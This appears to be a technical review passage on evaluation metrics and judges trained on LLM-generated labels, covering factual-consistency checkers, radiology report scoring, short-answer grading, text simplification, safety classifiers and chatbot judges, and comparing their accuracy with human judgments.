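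The second method starts from a human-written document. Tang and colleagues divide it into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They assume that these summaries are correct because the parts are short. They then delete one sentence at a time from each part and check automatically whether the rest still supports each fact in the summary. They also pair each summary with the other two parts, which might support it indirectly.

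Both methods remove information from the document and leave the claim fluent. The same claim can appear with one document that supports it and another that does not, so the student has to compare the claim with the document and can't rely on odd wording. This avoids one of the main problems with damaged summaries, although nearly all the examples are still artificial.

The labels were less accurate than TrueTeacher's. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method and discussed their disagreements to reach final verdicts. 80% of the first method's labels and 78% of the second's matched these verdicts, though with only 40 examples, the true figures could be about 12 points higher or lower. The researchers' first answers matched the final verdicts 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the examples were hard to judge.

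Tang and colleagues combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from ANLI and trained several small models. They tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, their own collection of ten human-labelled datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Metric | Training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
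| GPT-4 (judge) | None (prompted) | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | 74.7% |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million from existing datasets | 70.4% |
| Same model as MiniCheck | 163,000 ANLI | 61.4% |
| Same model as MiniCheck | 21,000 ANLI | 59.9% |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4's accuracy, and checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. When MiniCheck was trained without the synthetic examples, its accuracy fell by 14.8 points.

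Much of that gain came from a better cut-off. The scores in the table use a fixed cut-off, usually 0.5. When Tang and colleagues used human-labelled examples to choose a cut-off for each dataset, the version trained on only 21,000 ANLI examples improved to 69.1% and MiniCheck to 75.1%, which reduced the gap to 6 points. Teams without human labels can't adjust the cut-off this way, so the synthetic examples help them most.

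The elaborate procedure seems to matter too. Tang and colleagues also tried simpler methods, asking GPT-4 directly for documents that did or did not support a claim, and inserting errors into summaries. Students trained on these simpler examples did poorly on held-out examples made with the full methods, and the one trained on inserted errors scored worse than chance on one set. All the test examples in this comparison were synthetic, so it doesn't show how much less these students would agree with people.

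### Larger students and stronger teachers

MiniCheck still used human labels from ANLI. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a student entirely on examples that LLMs wrote and labelled. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one claim for each of 86,024 web documents, and half of the claims were supported by their documents. Two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then gave a verdict and an explanation for each claim, and the student learned to prefer the larger model's response. *HalluGuard* kept only cases where the larger model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models also preferred its response.

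The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, improved from 73.8% to 75.7% on a newer version of LLM-AggreFact. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.6%, so training closed half of the gap. A later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4%. The student's accuracy rose by 11.2 points on claims from Wikipedia but fell by 3.8 points on summaries of CNN articles. LLM labels added less here than in MiniCheck, probably because the student could do the task fairly well before training.

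In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter student to explain its verdicts. They started with ANLI and synthetic examples of MiniCheck's two kinds, all of which already had labels. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each example, and they discarded examples where its verdict differed from the existing label. They also filtered for useful explanations and variety, then trained the student further with rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right answer. The student's average F1 over 12 human-labelled datasets was 86.4, compared with 84.4 for its teacher, 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

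Filtering the labels did help here. Without the check against existing labels, the student's F1 was 83.5. Two differences from TrueTeacher may explain why filtering helped, though neither explanation has direct experimental support. TrueTeacher's filter asked the teacher to check its own work, whereas Si and colleagues compared the teacher's labels with a separate source, which is more likely to expose the teacher's consistent mistakes. Their student also learned from the teacher's written reasoning, so each wrong verdict came with a wrong argument.

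Differences of a point or two on these benchmarks mean little. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues (2025) reported scores for their small model, ClearCheck, that average about 86 over 11 datasets. Si and colleagues measured about 80 for ClearCheck on datasets with the same names. Different prompts or settings might explain the gap, but it is much larger than the student's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2. The human labels are also imperfect. Seo and colleagues found that 9.1% of the examples in the original benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. Si and colleagues used the version that Seo and colleagues had cleaned.

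### Summaries from newer models

TrueTeacher's student learned from the errors of T5 models, which write less fluently than current LLMs. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the student on human-labelled summaries from older and newer models. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes its own detector. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

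| Test set | Generators | TrueTeacher | MiniCheck (7B) | GPT-4o (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Older fine-tuned models | 77.6% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| RAGTruth | Newer LLMs | 61.6% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| TofuEval (meetings) | Newer LLMs | 57.4% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| FaithBench | Newer LLMs, difficult cases | 53.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% |

TrueTeacher was almost as accurate as the others on summaries from older models, but much less accurate on summaries from newer ones. MiniCheck was about equally accurate on the first three sets, even though it was trained on artificial claims. Training on real outputs is therefore not enough if they come from outdated models, and carefully constructed examples can transfer better.

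Apart from the generators, a change of domain could also have contributed to TrueTeacher's decline, since it trained on news and the TofuEval set consists of summaries of meetings. Its F1 on that set, averaged over the two classes, was only 39.2%, which suggests that it gave most summaries the same label. If so, it might still have ranked them reasonably well, in which case a different cut-off would recover some of the accuracy.

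Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately made *FaithBench* difficult. They collected summaries from ten LLMs and kept articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. TrueTeacher and GPT-4o were among those detectors, so the selection probably lowered their scores. MiniCheck was not one of them, but it scored hardly better. Human annotators also struggled with these summaries. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved only after they discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues warn that their ranking of detectors applies only to such difficult cases.

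### Choosing a metric for a new dataset

Even for similar tasks, the best metric on one dataset may do badly on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested how well eight automatic scorers detect whether cited evidence supports sentences from generated answers. The main test used 1,610 human-labelled examples from four datasets, with a fifth dataset, HAGRID, as an independent check. The table shows ROC-AUC for five of the scorers. BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words and needs no training on labelled examples of this task. The MNLI and FEVER scorers are NLI models named after their training datasets.

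| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI | FEVER | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.791 |

Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as near-best on a dataset if its score was within the 95% confidence interval of the best one. None of the eight scorers was near-best on all four main datasets. The MNLI scorer was the best scorer on AttributedQA (0.904) but was close to chance on LFQA (0.531). It was trained on human labels, so metrics trained on LLM labels are not the only ones that can transfer poorly. MiniCheck, which was trained partly on LLM labels, scored 0.852 on LFQA.

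The cause of the MNLI scorer's failure is uncertain. Evidence in LFQA averages 321 words, compared with 103 in AttributedQA, and a model trained on short texts may be poor at combining information from many sentences. Doubling the scorer's input limit did not help. The MNLI scorer was the best of the eight on HAGRID, where answers are about as long as LFQA's but the evidence consists of short quotations, which is consistent with long evidence being the problem. But on evidence of 89 to 180 words, the same scorer reached 0.934 on AttributedQA and only 0.597 on ExpertQA, so length can't be the whole explanation.

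To measure how much performance is lost by using one scorer everywhere, Ding and colleagues calculated each scorer's regret, the difference between its ROC-AUC and that of the best scorer on the same dataset. MiniCheck's regret was about 0.06 on LFQA and averaged 0.044 over the four datasets, the lowest average of the eight scorers. On eight more datasets from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck was the best scorer on four and had an average regret of 0.015. These datasets are a more favorable test for MiniCheck because its developers assembled the benchmark, but its regret still reached 0.099 on one of them.

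A prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also avoided the collapse on LFQA. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.731 on ExpertQA to 0.918 on AttributedQA. The best automatic scorer reached 0.618 on ExpertQA, but BERTScore beat the judge on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch. The judge cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 examples. If those examples were mostly difficult, its reported results are too high. In a separate probe, two LLMs agreed with each other much more than with people.

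The scorer with the best average on other datasets can be a poor choice for a team with no labels for its own data. Ding and colleagues tested this selection rule by choosing a scorer on three datasets and using it on the fourth. The rule's average regret was 0.172, about four times that of using MiniCheck throughout. With AttributedQA held out, the rule chose BERTScore, which scored 0.692 on that dataset, while the MNLI scorer scored 0.904. With LFQA held out, it chose the MNLI scorer, which was barely better than chance there. MiniCheck's advantage was clear only once all four sets of human labels were available, so its low regret doesn't guarantee that it will work well on a fifth dataset. Ding and colleagues recommend comparing candidate scorers on a sample of the target data that people have labelled.

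## Metrics for medical reports, short answers, simplified text and unsafe content

Developers have also trained metrics on LLM labels to score radiology reports, mark short answers, rate simplified sentences and detect unsafe requests. These tasks differ in how much people agree on the right verdict and in whether the metric has a correct text to compare with. On some tasks the metric nearly matched the LLM that labeled its training data, but on one it failed to learn most of the LLM's ability.

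### Radiology reports

A radiology report describes what a scan shows. Researchers train models to write these reports from images. A metric then compares the model's report, called the candidate, with a radiologist's report on the same scan. Counting shared words is risky because "fluid around the lungs" and "no fluid around the lungs" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, each made up of a reference and a candidate. There were five kinds of candidate, with 20,000 pairs for each: reports from a report generator, real reports for other patients picked at random, real reports for other patients picked for their similarity to the reference, copies of the reference with sentences removed and shuffled, and copies with a finding's presence, size, severity or location changed. For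 each pair, GPT-4 counted the matching findings, listed errors in six categories (such as a false finding or a wrong location), and marked each error as clinically significant or not.

The student was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that had received extra training on medical text. It writes the same kind of error list, and a formula turns the list into a score:

GREEN score = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

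A candidate with four matched findings and one significant error scores 4/5, or 0.8. A candidate with no matched findings scores 0.

The main test against human judgment was ReXVal, a public dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 pairs of reports. The table shows how well several metrics agreed with those counts.

| Metric | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| GREEN formula with GPT-4's own error lists | 0.64 |
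| GREEN (student) | 0.63 |
| RadCliQ (simpler metrics, weighted to fit radiologists' error counts) | 0.61 |
| F1RadGraph (compares findings, using a model trained on human annotations) | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| BLEU | 0.35 |

The student did almost as well as GPT-4 and at least as well as the metrics that learned from human labels, though its lead over RadCliQ is well within the margin of error. Individual radiologists' counts correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.64. When Ostmeier and colleagues used the student's total number of errors instead of its score, the correlation with the radiologists rose to 0.79, the same as GPT-4's and close to the 0.81 they report for agreement between experts. They list these figures as Kendall correlations too, but 0.81 doesn't fit with 0.48 to 0.64, so they may come from a different calculation.

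Agreement with the teacher would have led to the wrong choice of student. On 10,000 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the 2.7-billion-parameter model came closest to GPT-4's counts of significant errors, differing by 0.63 on average, compared with 0.70 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But on ReXVal, the smaller model's counts differed from the radiologists' by 2.08 on average and the larger model's by 1.54. Ostmeier and colleagues chose the larger model partly on this evidence, so its ReXVal results may slightly overstate its accuracy.

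Two radiologists also chose which of two candidate reports they preferred for each of 100 X-rays, and the cases on which they disagreed were dropped. GREEN picked the preferred report 62% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75%, so this test does not clearly show that it does better than chance. The same formula applied to GPT-4's error lists picked the preferred report 68% of the time. Asking GPT-4 directly for its preference matched the radiologists' choice only 23% of the time, which suggests that the error list and formula helped a lot.

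GREEN agreed much less with radiologists on a newer set of reports. In *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists counted errors in 624 candidate reports from three recent generators, three for each of 208 reference reports. GREEN correlated with the number of significant errors better than the eight other metrics did, but its Kendall correlation was only −0.18, where negative is the right direction because better reports have fewer errors. Comparing only candidates for the same scan gave about −0.20. For missing findings, GREEN's correlation was −0.25, while two classifiers that check reports for a fixed list of conditions had correlations of about −0.5. For false findings, GREEN's correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

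The drop has several possible reasons. *CRIMSON* (2026), which introduces a competing metric, notes that each of ReXVal's candidate reports was picked to do well on a particular metric, so they were not a sample of ordinary generator output. The three recent generators may also have produced reports of more similar quality, which are harder to rank. Finally, ReXVal combines six radiologists' counts, which removes some of the noise in the human labels.

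Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, got a better result with GREEN on reports of chest CT scans. They took reports from seven generators and kept the 25 from each on which eight metrics disagreed most. GREEN's Spearman correlation with expert ratings of these 175 reports was 0.70, and the next best metric reached 0.53. Spearman correlations tend to be higher than Kendall ones, and only two reviewers supplied the ratings. The figure also may not hold for typical reports, since these were chosen because the metrics disagreed on them. Still, the result is encouraging for a metric trained on X-ray reports.

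### GREEN on CT, MRI and ultrasound

Ostmeier and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 50,000 pairs of reports from other kinds of scan, including CT, MRI and ultrasound. They had no report generators for most of these, so they made candidates by rearranging, removing or swapping sentences and by having GPT-4 insert errors. They then tested the student on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each. The X-ray version's error count was off by 5.3 on average, and the version with the extra training was off by 3.1. This is a clear improvement, but 3.1 is still a large miscount when there are only about nine errors, and 15 pairs is a very small test.

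For *RadEval*, Xu and colleagues trained a smaller student, Gemma 2B, on the original labels plus another 50,000 pairs covering CT, MRI and ultrasound. The student takes two to three seconds per report, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of larger models. Their radiologists only reviewed chest X-ray reports, so there is no human test of the new student on CT, MRI or ultrasound reports. Sharma and colleagues describe the GREEN they tested as built on X-ray data, so their result probably doesn't apply to the new version.

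Other researchers have reported problems with GREEN outside X-rays. *brat* (2025), a study of brain MRI, reports that GREEN's written evaluations contained many errors, and recommends human evaluation or a stronger model instead. *RadAgent* (2026) describes a length bias on chest CT reports, which often list many normal structures. For example, a reference might mention two abnormalities and twelve normal structures, while the candidate describes only the two abnormalities. If GREEN counts every missing normal statement as a significant error, the candidate scores 2/14, or 0.14, even though it missed no abnormality. More labels of the same kind would not fix this, because the formula gives normal and abnormal findings the same weight.

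### Short answers with a known solution

Many benchmarks for language models have short correct answers, such as a letter, a name or a number. Developers usually tell the model to finish with "Final answer:" and extract whatever follows. This method marks a correct answer as wrong if the model ignores the format or adds a few words. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) found that the method lowered Llama 3 70B's measured accuracy on mathematics by 30 percentage points.

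The answers came from 36 models on 15 benchmarks. The teacher, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference. The student was EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters that outputs a probability instead of text. It was trained on about a million labels from seven of the benchmarks.

Eleven people checked a random sample of the teacher's labels. Their 3,212 annotations matched the teacher's labels 97.5% of the time overall and at least 96.3% of the time on every benchmark. About a third of the 80 disagreements involved ambiguous answers that could reasonably count as right or wrong. Misreadings by the annotators accounted for 19% of the disagreements, and misreadings by the teacher for 17%.

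Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the student's accuracy against the teacher's labels rather than human labels. This choice matters less here than in most studies. If the teacher and people differ on only 2.5% of answers, the student's agreement with people is within 2.5 points of its agreement with the teacher. A student that matches the teacher on 90% of answers must therefore match people on 87.5% to 92.5%. If the student's disagreements with the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the figure is 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.025, or 88%, where the second term covers answers on which the student is right and the teacher is wrong.

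The next table averages their results by type of task. "New" benchmarks contributed nothing to the student's training data.

| Task | Benchmarks | Text extraction | Gemma 3 12B (judge) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Familiar | 88.4% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Multiple choice | New | 83.1% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Answers from a passage | Familiar | 74.0% | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| Answers from a passage | New | 72.0% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
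| Mathematics | Familiar | 83.9% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Mathematics | New | 89.5% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

On most tasks, the student was about as accurate as a judge more than fifty times its size. The exception was scoring answers based on a passage, where the student was more accurate than the judge on familiar benchmarks but less accurate on new ones. Its advantage on the familiar benchmarks probably came partly from learning how the teacher labeled those datasets.

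The student scored 89.8% and 92.5% on two of the new mathematics benchmarks, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 80% and 85%, because these benchmarks use competition problems that the models mostly got wrong.

When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left four model families out of the training data, the student's accuracy on those models' answers usually fell by less than a point, and by 3 points at most. Accuracy could fall further when the answer format changed. A student trained on answers that ended with "Final answer:" was 84.3% accurate on free-form answers drawn from a passage, compared with 91.6% for a student trained on free-form answers. On mathematics the difference was only 0.4 points.

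They also trained a student without showing it the questions. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on answers drawn from a passage but hardly changed on multiple choice and mathematics. On those two tasks, the student mostly has to judge whether two short texts give the same answer. This may explain why 100,000 labels worked about as well as a million on these tasks. It may also explain why a student fine-tuned only on English was at least 95.8% accurate on a multiple-choice benchmark in eleven other languages.

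### Simplified text

Text simplification means rewriting a difficult sentence so that more people can understand it. There is no single correct result, and people's ratings often conflict. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, looked at an existing dataset of simplified news in which annotators' agreement on simplicity was only 0.054, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

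SynthSimpliEval is a new benchmark of 260 difficult sentences, most of which a language model wrote. Llama 3 models of four sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, simplified each sentence. Three experts in language technology rated the simplified versions of 20 of the sentences. Their agreement was 0.671, and they generally preferred the larger models' versions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.759 between rating and model size. Clearer instructions may have raised the agreement, and the wide range of model sizes probably did too, because large differences in quality are easier to see.

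Based on this small test, Liu and colleagues used model size as a stand-in for quality. A metric does well on their benchmark if it gives higher scores to simplifications from larger models. They tested existing metrics, the average score from a panel of seven judges, and a new student model.

| Metric | Spearman correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Panel of seven judges | 0.683 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (judge and teacher) | 0.626 |
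| New student | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.064 |
| LENS (trained on human ratings) | 0.041 |
| SLE (learned) | −0.264 |

The experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that learned metrics trained on the panel's ratings are "closing the gap" with the panel. The student closed about a quarter of the gap between BERTScore and the panel. It also learned from a single judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, rather than from the panel. It was a new network similar to existing metrics rather than a retrained version of one. In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe its correlation as much lower than the full model's.

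The student was trained on only about 800 labels, from 400 sentences that were each simplified by two Llama models. An existing model converted each original sentence and its simplification into 768 numbers representing their meaning, and the student, a small network with 64 units, predicted the judge's score from the two sets of numbers. Such representations tend to place sentences with the same meaning close together, so they may discard much of the difference between a simple sentence and a difficult one. The network also had roughly 200,000 adjustable weights, far more than the number of labels, so it could easily memorise noise. The experiment does not show which of these problems mattered most.

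The tests of the student did not use human ratings. Model size is also a rough measure of quality, since a 1-billion-parameter model will sometimes write the best version of a sentence. Even the experts' ratings did not track model size perfectly, so the panel's 0.683 may be close to the highest score a good metric could get.

### Unsafe requests

Chatbot developers often run a classifier, called a guard model, that checks users' requests for dangerous content. A guard model judges requests instead of generated text, but developers can train it on LLM labels as they would a metric. Current guard models are large enough to need a graphics processor. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) wanted one that runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

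Their teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta had specialised for this task. It labelled about 97,000 requests from 24 public datasets as safe or as belonging to one of seven categories, such as physical harm, self-harm or harmful advice. The students ranged from a formula that weighs words and letter sequences to a language model with 500 million parameters.

The test set had 6,361 requests that the teacher had not labelled. The labels came from existing safety benchmarks, whose categories Cruz Filho and colleagues converted to their own seven, and from 600 requests that other datasets had marked as harmless. This test is separate from the teacher's labels, but it doesn't fully replace a test on human labels, because nobody measured how well the converted labels match human judgment.

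The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, on a balanced set of harmful requests and on a set with adversarial wording. The last column shows how often each model flagged a harmless request.

| Model | Balanced set | Adversarial set | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (student) | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
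| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters (student) | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Word and letter sequences (student) | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The teacher scored about 0.05 higher than both neural students on the balanced set. DistilBERT's lead on the adversarial set is within the margin of error, and so is Qwen's lower rate of false alarms (23 instead of 29). The word-and-letter model flags a quarter of harmless requests, but it looks like the best student on the balanced set because that set contains no harmless requests.

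DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds to answer on a desktop processor, and a compressed version of Qwen took about 128 milliseconds. Compression lowered Qwen's score on the balanced set from 0.503 to 0.467, so the version a team would run on modest hardware scores lower than the one in the table.

Cruz Filho and colleagues found two consistent mistakes in the teacher's labels. The teacher often missed private personal data, and it labelled some requests safe even though they came from two datasets that contain only harmful requests. They corrected the first mistake in 1,711 labels. For the second, they took the label from a backup source or, in 90 cases, dropped the request. In a test with one of the weakest students, these corrections made no clear difference. Giving more weight to rare categories mattered much more. About two thirds of the requests were safe, and without the extra weight,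 the same student labelled too many requests safe, which lowered its score on the balanced set from 0.422 to 0.251.

Every model missed about six in seven requests in the harmful advice category, with recall of about 0.14 on the full test set. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because the teacher and much smaller students failed in the same way. The definition may well be unclear, but the students learned from the teacher's labels, so they would probably share its failure even if the definition were perfect. A model trained on human labels for this category would better test their explanation.

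### Comparing the four tasks

The table orders the tasks roughly by how objective the right verdict is. The results use different measures, so only the teacher and student in the same row are comparable. For short answers, the student's figure is its agreement with the teacher.

| Task | Reference | LLM labels | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | The correct answer | About 1 million | 97.5% agreement with people | 88–99.7% agreement with the teacher |
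| Radiology reports | One radiologist's report | 100,000 | 0.64 (ReXVal) | 0.63 |
| Unsafe requests | None | About 97,000 | 0.556 (balanced set) | 0.503 |
| Simplified text | None | About 800 | 0.626 (model size) | 0.22 |

An objective criterion mainly helps the teacher label accurately. People rarely disagree about whether "2.00" is the same answer as "2", so a capable model can label a million answers with few mistakes. But whether a request counts as harmful advice depends on a policy, and a teacher that applies a slightly different policy will make systematic errors.

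A reference makes the task easier because the student model can compare two texts instead of judging one alone. That probably explains how an encoder with 210 million parameters performed about as well as large judges at marking answers. But the reference has to contain what matters and little else. The correct letter in a multiple-choice test meets this requirement, while a radiologist's report also includes normal findings that another radiologist might leave out. None of the four studies trained a student both with and without the reference, so the size of this effect is unknown.

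Similarity between training and test texts had mixed effects. The short-answer student still worked on text from new generators but was less accurate when the answer format changed, and GREEN's correlation with radiologists was far lower on the *RadEval* reports than on ReXVal. In simplification, most test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences, but the student still had the worst result. A student can still do badly on texts similar to its training data if it has too few labels or cannot represent the relevant differences.

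The tasks with more objective criteria also had more labels, and the simplification student was by far the smallest. Four studies are too few to separate these causes, but they do suggest different remedies. In simplification, the teacher did well but the student lost most of that ability, so the first thing to try is a larger student with more labels. For unsafe requests, the teacher failed to flag about a quarter of the harmful ones, so the labels need improving first.

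## Judges of chatbot answers and their performance on newer models

Users can ask a chatbot almost anything, so a metric for its answers can't rely on a single criterion or a reference answer. Most judges for this task read a request and two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to provide the reward when training them.

### Training a judge on pairs with a known order

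The strongest result for training without human labels comes from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 20,582 requests that people had written to a chatbot and had Mixtral, an open language model, answer each one. Mixtral then altered each request and wrote a good answer to the altered version. For example, the original request might ask for a one-sentence summary of the article about the Mill Street bridge, and the altered one might ask how the closure affects bus passengers. A good answer to the second request mentions Station Road and leaves out the vote, so it is a bad answer to the first. The researchers therefore know which answer to the original request should be better without anyone comparing the two.

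The judge, Llama 3 70B, also had to learn to explain its verdicts. For each pair, a model wrote 15 judgments. Wang and colleagues kept one whose verdict matched the known order, and dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama on the judgments they kept. The new judge then wrote the judgments for the next round, in which they fine-tuned the original Llama again. As the judge improves, it should find the right verdict for more of the difficult pairs, so fewer are dropped.

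This filter checks only the verdict, so a judgment with poor reasoning can pass. It also can't reliably catch a wrong label. If the altered request is so close to the original that both answers are good, at least one of 15 attempts will probably still match the assumed ranking.

The main test was RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The human labels in the comparison came from HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 annotations.

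| Training labels for Llama 3 70B | Rounds | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.4 |
| Altered requests | 1 | 83.9 |
| Altered requests | 5 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2 (human) | 1 | 85.6 |
| HelpSteer2 (human) | 4 | 87.0 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a score of 88.3 with synthetic pairs against 85.6 with human labels, but the first score came after five rounds of training and the second after one. After one round each, the human labels were ahead. With repeated training on both, the gap was 1.3 points. A different kind of model, which outputs a score without reasoning, reached 88.8 with the same human labels. The synthetic pairs were therefore about as useful as this human dataset, which is impressive given that they needed no human annotation.

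The gains were uneven. The score for difficult chat rose from 58.9 to 84.2 and the score for safety from 69.2 to 91.5, but the score for reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0. One round of training on human labels raised the reasoning score to 86.7. Part of the difficult chat category comes from LLMBar, a test set in which many of the worse answers respond to a similar but different request. The worse answers in the training pairs had the same flaw, which may explain some of the gain in that category.

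The judge improved less when tested against human judgments. On MT-Bench, where people chose between two chatbots' answers, it agreed with them 77.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after five rounds. GPT-4 agreed with them 79.1% of the time, so there may have been little room to improve. On pairs from HelpSteer2 that people had rated, the judge's average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

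Altering the request gave a RewardBench score of 83.8, compared with 80.7 for simply asking the model for a bad answer. The method still depends on earlier human judgment. Wang and colleagues note that the starting model must already be reasonably aligned with human preferences, and they tested only a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Later judges and newer benchmarks

Two later projects reused these pairs but changed how the judge learned from them. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model plan how to evaluate the answers to each request before seeing them. They trained this judge, EvalPlanner, to prefer plans and reasoning that led to the right verdict over those that led to a wrong one. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its written reasoning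 led to the right verdict.

Both projects also added mathematics problems, treating a correct solution as the better answer and an incorrect one as the worse. These pairs made up about 5,000 of J1's 22,000. Labeling them requires known answers to the problems but no human preferences.

The next table compares the judges with Llama 3.3 70B, the model both started from. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if the judge reaches it again when the order of the two answers is swapped.

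| Benchmark | What decides the better answer | Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | Constraints in the request | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Correctness | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | People's votes | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

Training clearly helped when one answer was wrong or ignored an instruction, but it made almost no difference to how often the judge agreed with people's votes on a chatbot comparison site. J1 gained 0.4 points there, which could easily be chance in a test of about 10,000 pairs. Training may have helped less on this test because only one answer in each training pair solves the problem or addresses the request, whereas voters often choose between two answers that both do. A smaller J1 with 8 billion parameters did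 agree with voters more often after training, rising from 56.4% to 60.3%, but it started only slightly above chance.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time, which is closer to an ordinary metric. They trained it on the same pairs and rewarded it when it gave the better answer the higher score. On PPE Correctness, the 70-billion-parameter version scored the better answer higher in 65.0% of pairs. The version that compares two answers chose the better one in both orders for only 61.2% of pairs.

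RewardBench has become a weak guide to the quality of judges that score near the top of its range. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer tests sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Their own 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 70.6% of the votes in PPE Preference, so a model can do better than J1's 66.3%. However, it was trained on 26 million pairs, and people checked some of the labels and supplied examples to guide the language models that labelled others.

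### Whether fine-tuned judges become narrow classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives a much less favourable account of trained judges. It covers four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's labels, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's, and Auto-J on human preferences. Each had done well on its own developers' test set, and Huang and colleagues tested each on the others' sets.

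The first three columns of results show how often a judge chose the same answer as the label, or correctly called a tie. The last column shows the Pearson correlation with scores for single answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) | Prometheus test (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
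| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Changing the evaluation format hurt the judges' performance most. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and its results in the first three columns come from scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores. When asked to choose between two answers directly, it was right only 24.6% of the time on the JudgeLM test. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare answers, and their scores for single answers correlated only weakly with the labels. But judges often performed adequately on another project's data when the format stayed the same. On PandaLM's own test, Auto-J outperformed PandaLM and JudgeLM nearly matched it.

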